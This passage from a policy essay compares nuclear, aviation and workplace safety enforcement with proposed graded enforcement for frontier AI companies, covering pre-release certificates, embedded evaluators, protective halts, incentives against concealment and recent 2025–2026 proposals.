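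The NRC also had a chance to act earlier. In 2001, it asked plants of this type to check their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a shutdown planned for the following March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then dropped it and accepted a mid-February date. GAO found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding when to shut a plant down. The NRC's estimate of the risk was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepted. *Davis-Besse*, from the campaign group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, later criticized the NRC for abandoning the order.

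The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy roughly $600 million. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that its employees had given the NRC false information before the discovery. When a shutdown costs a company about a hundred times more than a fine, the company has a strong motive to hide whatever might cause a shutdown.

The NRC changed its practices afterwards. Its senior managers accepted 49 of the 51 recommendations in *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, and the agency closely monitored FirstEnergy's management until 2009.

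### Aviation's gentle inspectors and emergency powers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve aircraft designs, factories, airlines and pilots before an airline can carry passengers.

The FAA can be lenient with the airlines and pilots it has approved. Under its Compliance Program, which began in 2015, an inspector who finds a violation first asks why it happened. If the cause was an honest mistake, a flawed procedure or poor training, and the airline or pilot is willing and able to fix it, the inspector relies on advice or retraining and then checks that it worked. Deliberate or reckless violations, and problems that the airline or pilot fails to fix, go to formal enforcement, which can bring a fine or the suspension or revocation of a certificate.

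In an emergency, the FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate immediately. The holder can ask the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, to review whether there was an emergency. The board must rule on that question within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60 days.

Both the gentle approach and the emergency powers have sometimes failed. In 2020, the Transportation Department's inspector general criticized the FAA's patience with Southwest Airlines, which had carried more than 17 million passengers on second-hand aircraft before anyone confirmed that the planes met US standards.

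The Boeing 737 MAX was a much worse failure. Boeing employees had done much of the approval work for the FAA, which did not fully understand a new flight control system that could push the nose down. A crash in October 2018 killed 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's 45-year life, an average of one every three years. A second crash came within five months and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

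At Davis-Besse and with the 737 MAX, regulators had a serious warning and the power to stop operations. Both times, they let operations continue for a while because stopping would have been expensive and the danger was uncertain. An AI regulator would face the same temptation, so it needs to decide in advance what evidence will trigger a halt.

### Workplace inspectors who start with the risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses a more general method that could apply to almost any industry. Under its *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*, the inspector first asks whether anyone is at risk of serious injury now, and deals with any such risk before anything else.

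The inspector then works out the risk gap, which is the difference between the actual risk and the risk that would remain if the firm obeyed the law. A wide gap calls for a strong response, especially if the firm has ignored a clear and authoritative standard. The result is an initial enforcement expectation, which can range from spoken advice to a formal notice or prosecution.

The inspector considers the firm's record and attitude only after that, and these can move the response up or down. A factory that runs a metal press without a guard can therefore expect a notice on the first visit, even if the owner apologizes. The model keeps some of Ayres and Braithwaite's responsiveness, but only to adjust the first response.

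The inspector can issue a prohibition notice to stop dangerous work if there is a risk of serious injury, without alleging a violation. An appeal does not automatically suspend the notice, as HSE's *Types of notice* explains. The same facts may also lead to a prosecution, according to HSE's *Improvement and prohibition notices*, but that is a separate decision.

Inspectors sometimes make mistakes. In 2013, an inspector issued a notice to Chevron because corrosion seemed to have weakened the stairways to a helicopter deck on a North Sea installation. Chevron had the metal tested and found it was strong enough. In 2018, the UK Supreme Court ruled that tribunals could use such later evidence to cancel a notice, which would clear the company's name. Inspectors could still issue notices based on what they saw at the time.

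### Nuclear operators who police one another

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the American nuclear industry has policed itself since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The title refers to the companies' belief that another accident at any plant could ruin them all.

The institute sends teams, which include engineers on loan from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant. At a private annual meeting, the chief executives learn how their plants compare. Rees found that embarrassment in front of their peers moved executives who might have dismissed a government fine. The reports stay confidential, which encourages plant staff to be frank with the inspectors.

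Peer pressure still depended on the NRC's threat to close plants. Even with both in place, the companies and the regulator missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse because they shared a mistaken belief about leaks.

AI companies are also hostages of each other, since one disaster could bring harsh rules or public anger on all of them. But most American utilities in the period Rees studied were regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by teaching another utility how to run its plant safely. AI companies compete directly, and details of how one company tests or protects its models could be commercially valuable to its rivals.

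### What AI regulators would have to do without

The most obvious gap is the lack of agreed standards. Under HSE's model, the recommended response tends to be softer when the standard is unclear, which makes sense for ordinary workplaces. An AI regulator that copied it today would respond most softly to the newest risks, because nobody has had time to write standards for them. Some work has begun, and six companies have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

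AI regulators also know less about how their technology fails, so the NRC's colors would give their guesses more authority than they deserve.

The third gap is licensing. An NRC inspector can start with a conversation partly because the operator already holds a licence, while an AI company in the United States needs no permission to train a model.

The NRC explains that it first relied on very conservative judgments because the industry was less mature, and that it moved to its present system after four decades of operating experience. This suggests that an AI regulator should start with tight controls and relax them as it learns, at least for the most dangerous activities.

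### Permission before the dangerous step

Requiring permission before a dangerous step is the surest way to avoid having to learn from a disaster. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring a "safety case" for every offshore installation, a written argument, with evidence, that the operator has controlled the major risks. The regulator must accept it before the installation can operate.

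Requiring a certificate before the release of every frontier AI model would make a skipped test much easier to detect. At present, a regulator has to find out what happened inside the company. Under a certificate rule, a company that skipped the test could not gain a head start simply by keeping quiet, because it would have to forge the certificate or break the law openly by releasing the model without one.

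A certificate at release would not have helped with the theft in the third example, because that company had decided not to release its dangerous model. The regulator would have to check security before the company trains a model likely to be dangerous or uses it internally.

The obvious drawback is delay, including for useful models that are safe. Suppose 2 percent of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 95 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 19 dangerous ones and 49 safe ones, so most of the flagged models would be safe.

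A second test would help. Suppose it takes 21 days, has the same error rates and makes errors independently of the first. If the regulator blocks only models that fail both tests, it will block about 18 dangerous models and two or three safe ones. The false alarms and the extra testing add an average of only 1.4 days per model. But the second test will also clear about one of the dangerous models that the first test caught. And if both tests have the same blind spot, the second adds delay without much extra safety.

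### Acting on early warnings without encouraging concealment

A regulator that cannot estimate the probability of a disaster can still grade its response by how many safeguards remain. If a company skips a test but runs the model only on its own servers, it still has its filters and can withdraw the model. A company that skips the same test and publishes the weights has neither safeguard, so it deserves a much stronger response.

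Counting safeguards is cruder than the NRC's method, and some safeguards may be weaker than they appear. At Davis-Besse, the plan to catch leaks early did not work as a safeguard because nobody looked for leaks carefully enough.

If early warnings bring tougher treatment, companies will be tempted to hide them. Suppose admitting a fault would lead to a halt costing $100 million. The company thinks that if it hides the fault, there is a 20 percent chance the regulator will find it, impose the same halt and add a penalty. Admitting the fault has the lower expected cost only if the penalty is above $400 million.

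The regulator can reduce the required penalty in two ways. If better monitoring raises the chance of discovery to 50 percent, a penalty of just over $100 million is enough. Alternatively, the regulator can offer a faster review to companies that report their own faults. If that halves the cost of the halt, a penalty of just over $150 million is enough, even if the chance of discovery stays at 20 percent.

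A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days, through a confidential system run by NASA, can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. The NRC keeps fines for concealment. An AI regulator could do both by being lenient with a company that promptly reports skipping a test and severely penalizing one that falsifies a test result.

### A halt that is not a punishment

Regulators hesitate to stop a company when doing so amounts to finding it at fault. HSE's prohibition notice avoids this problem because it depends on danger, not blame. An AI regulator with a similar power could suspend a model on the day it learned that the company hadn't tested it, then take months to decide whether the company deserved a fine.

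A separate halt also makes mistakes easier to admit, because if the company runs the test and the model is harmless, the regulator can lift the halt without conceding that it accused anyone wrongly. It could also compensate companies for false alarms, which would give them less reason to conceal faults. But a regulator that had to pay for its mistakes might wait too long to order a halt, as the FAA did before grounding the 737 MAX.

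Officials could also misuse such a power to punish a company the government dislikes. Aviation offers the best protection against this, because an independent body must review the emergency within days. A judge or board could do the same for AI if the law required the agency to state the danger, the evidence and what the company must do to resume.

Even with clear procedures, deciding whether to block a model takes judgment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that disputes over these decisions are probably unavoidable, given the state of the science. Lifland would still give the government the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

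### Inspectors who never leave

The NRC normally stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear site and moves them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the operator. They can walk through the plant on any day without waiting for a report.

An evaluator based inside an AI company would shorten the rounds in the same way. Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip. An evaluator who could read internal incident reports might have learned of the tip within days of the company noticing. The evaluator could also watch a safety test as it ran, so the regulator would not have to reconstruct it later from a summary.

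Giving outside evaluators access to AI companies achieves little on its own. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who writes about technology and politics, objects to comparing these evaluators to bank examiners, who have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Rees's study supports him, since even a respected industry body needed the NRC's power to close plants. An evaluator who finds a skipped test must be able to report it to somebody who can stop the model.

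The next table applies these ideas to the three example violations, with a starting level that depends on the hazard, as in HSE's model.

| | Late incident report | Skipped safety test | Badly protected dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | None needed | Certificate before release | Security inspection before training or internal use |
| Response to early warnings | Repeated lateness brings a check of incident records | First omission brings a review of all recent tests | Weak security counts as a grave breach before anyone breaks in |
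| Protective halt | None | Suspend the model until the company runs the test | Take the model offline until it is secure |
| Starting level | Persuasion | Formal order, with a fine if the omission was deliberate | Binding order, and removal of managers who cannot carry it out |
| Shorter rounds | Evaluator sees incident records | Evaluator watches the test | Frequent surprise attempts to break in |

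The regulator handles the late report at the base of the pyramid. Under the earlier rule for starting strict, it begins higher up for the other two violations. It can still move down once the company has passed its tests for a year or two, as the NRC does with a plant that fixes its problems.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Several recent proposals for AI contain parts of this design. The most detailed from inside the industry is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive. It outlines a federal law under five headings: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry.

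The plan would begin checks before release. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. The government could use a defined administrative process to block training, internal use or release. This power is stronger than the one in the draft bill Anthropic circulated a month earlier, which required the government to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

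Amodei would also give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. But none of his five headings covers a scale of penalties, so the plan gives more guidance on permission and monitoring than on how to respond to a company that files a careless risk assessment.

His speed limit is another kind of permission. A significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before its developer could use it to help build the next one. This would give evaluators time to find problems before a flawed model could influence its successors. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated what such delays would achieve:

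| Delay | Estimated effect (median) |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days before each new model can help with AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |
| 14 days before each new model can help with AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
| One six-week delay to a training run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |

Anthropic has adopted the second as an experiment and the third for its next model. The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the last is slightly too low, but they suggest that a short wait for every model slows dangerous progress more than a single longer delay. A regulator should therefore choose the step it controls at least as carefully as the length of the wait.

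In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that legal duties should depend mainly on the characteristics of the company, such as its spending on AI research, rather than on the computing power used for a particular model. This suits graded enforcement because security and internal research concern the whole company, and a regulator that oversees the company can keep one record of its conduct across every model. But a small company could build or copy a dangerous model without spending enough for the rules to cover it.

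The White House has relied on voluntary promises. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that six companies signed an accord on safety practices in September 2026. In December, the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. Auditors could still catch a skipped test before release, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one it finds too strict. The accord alone does not oblige the company to wait for the auditor's approval.

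The bills in Congress would add legal force but differ on who should do the checking. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, while the other two bills would rely on independent organizations, according to Hashim and colleagues. Government evaluators have less reason to please the company, but the government may struggle to hire enough of them. Under the SAFE AI Act, officials could issue emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If eight companies each released a frontier model every three months, 48 would reach the public in that time.

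A company could use its compliance with any of these schemes as an excuse after an accident. Amodei argues that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but says it is not enough on its own. Shavell used models to reach a similar conclusion about regulation and lawsuits in general.

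### Would rivals abroad benefit?

A company that waits for permission may lose ground to competitors in countries that require none. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is a very substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A national rule keeps those companies from losing ground to one another, because all of them have to wait, but they could still lose ground to Chinese developers.

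Amodei would protect the American lead by blocking chip exports to China and remote access to data centers. Lifland thinks this would not be enough, because making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He thinks the United States should therefore pause and try to negotiate an international agreement.

Graded enforcement needs much less time than that. A 21-day test shortens a company's lead by three weeks at most, and by less if the company can work on its next model in the meantime. The objection is stronger against long waiting periods, and stronger still against a general pause. A government could also require foreign developers to pass the same tests before selling their models in its market, though it could not stop them from publishing weights elsewhere.

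For security rules, however, preserving an American company's lead is a reason to enforce. Foreign governments and companies are among those most likely to steal a frontier model, and a stolen copy would save them the months of work it took to build. An order to protect the model's weights may slow the American company slightly, but it also protects the company's lead.
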